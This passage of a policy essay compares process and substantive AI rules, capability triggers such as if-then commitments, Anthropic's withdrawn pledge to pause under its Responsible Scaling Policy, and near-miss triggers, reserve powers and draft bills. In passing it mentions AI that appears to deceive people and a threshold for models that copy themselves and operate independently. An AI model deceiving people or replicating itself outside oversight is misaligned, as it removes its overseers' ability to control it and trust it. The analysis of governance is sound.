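The reply depends on the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how they do it, by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge and usually cost much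 less. For example, a company that is wrongly required to register only has to fill in some unnecessary forms.

The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to require more disclosure from large AI companies and to protect outside researchers.

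The harder dispute is over substantive rules against catastrophes that have never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They are right that any single number would be mostly guesswork. But the lack of data does not make the probability low, as the 3/n calculation shows, and a government still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

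A high standard of evidence can work if evidence other than past harm counts. Experiments can test whether a model helps novices with the hardest steps of making a weapon, and evaluators can check whether it breaks into real computers during tests. Such results can justify restrictions before an attack. Requiring proof of past harm doesn't work for a catastrophe that happens only once, because it means waiting however great the risk is.

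### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is activated by a test result instead of an incident. In Karnofsky's version, the if-then commitment, a model with a certain ability must have certain safeguards in place, and the developer delays release or further development until it does. Karnofsky (2024) noted that industry leaders and governments were interested in the idea.

His main example is an ordinary graduate with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies once a model's advice could give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it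 should not release or even keep the model.

People who expect an AI ability soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept a rule that requires safeguards only once tests detect that ability. The safeguards take effect when they are needed, and if the ability never arrives, little is lost beyond the cost of testing.

It is hard to test whether an AI model could help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build and release one. They could give novices a harmless task with similar technical challenges, but this is slow and expensive, so they mostly ask the model questions about biology or chemistry instead. A model that answers badly is probably safe, although the testers may not have known how to get the best out of it. One that answers well may still be useless to a novice whose experiment has gone wrong in a way that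 no textbook describes.

Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a model is fairly close to having a dangerous ability. This makes it less likely that the ability will be missed, but some harmless models will face expensive safeguards. Capability triggers also work better for sudden catastrophes than for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

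Anthropic tried this idea for the longest time. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied safeguards to its models' abilities, and it committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

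The policy had changed the company's behaviour before then. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable, and it kept these safeguards in the new version of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the policy. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve, including protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report considered "currently not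 possible".

Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a very costly pause. They also point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency. A later version widened the clause to cover cases where competitors reached a threshold without equivalent protection.

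Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has made its models safe and Anthropic has not yet done the same. These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would be most damaging to Anthropic and possibly most useful to everyone else.

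Anthropic kept the less burdensome safeguards, which it could maintain alone, and withdrew the one that would have let its competitors overtake it. This fits the theory of free-riding, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave nearly the same explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. The safeguards that survived show that this second conclusion is too broad.

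This is one company's decision, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Nobody can know whether it would have paused. But a trigger that a company can remove before it becomes burdensome gives the public little protection. Anthropic published three further versions of the policy by 26 May. Revising a technical document this often is sensible, but it seriously weakens the policy as a promise.

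A statute would solve part of this because it could bind every developer that sells in a country, so a careful company would not lose customers there to a careless one. It would not make the tests clearer, and developers outside its reach could continue. Karnofsky, who later led the development of the policy that dropped the pause, wrote in a 2024 paper that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and that regulation would eventually be necessary.

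The law would also have to specify who has the burden of proof when a result is unclear. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but would have to delay if the developer had to show it was safe. Putting the burden on the developer makes more sense for weights that nobody can recall after release, while putting it on the regulator makes more sense for a minor update to a model that its developer can switch off.

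Legislators may still tie the rules to the wrong ability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people. It argues that models have now met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause. But the imagined triggers may have been poor ones. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that one of its own triggers, an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, did not justify stricter safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer revises a threshold because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient, which is a good reason to let somebody else make that decision.

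### Near misses, reserve powers and draft bills

Near-miss triggers give governments more events to learn from. If a certain kind of catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average, with 100 near misses for each one, officials would see about two near misses a year. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and some disasters may come without warning.

The trigger also makes incidents harder to attribute and companies more likely to conceal them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible fault in an email, a lawyer could later use it against the company. The prospect of a new law would add to that fear, so companies would first have to be required to keep records. Near misses work better as triggers for an investigation than for a law, because many alarms would be false.

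Reserve powers deal most directly with speed. If a minister could impose a safeguard within one month of a warning, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by about a fifth in that time, assuming that length doubles every 3.6 months. During a nine-month legislative process, it would grow about sixfold. For open-weight models, the power would have to include delaying a release, since an order issued the day after would achieve very little.

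Such a power could easily go wrong. A minister might hold back a useful medical model because of a misleading test, or punish a company that had criticised the government. Even if it were never used, the power could make developers launch elsewhere first. An order that expired after 60 days unless parliament renewed it would limit the damage. The minister would also need advisers who could interpret the evidence, though METR's experience suggests they would sometimes be unsure.

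Bills drafted in advance are cheaper and give ministers no new power. Existing bills helped legislators respond quickly to the LIBOR scandal and the sulfanilamide deaths. But drafting early saves only the drafting time. If that is three of the nine months, the length of tasks AI can complete could still triple in the remaining six.

A draft can also become outdated, especially if it relies on a computation threshold. Officials would have to revise it regularly, and each revision would give companies another chance to weaken it with little public attention. In a crisis, legislators might pass it without checking whether it addressed what had gone wrong, as Romano says they did after Enron. A parliament could reduce this problem by passing the reporting duties now and keeping only the release rules in draft.
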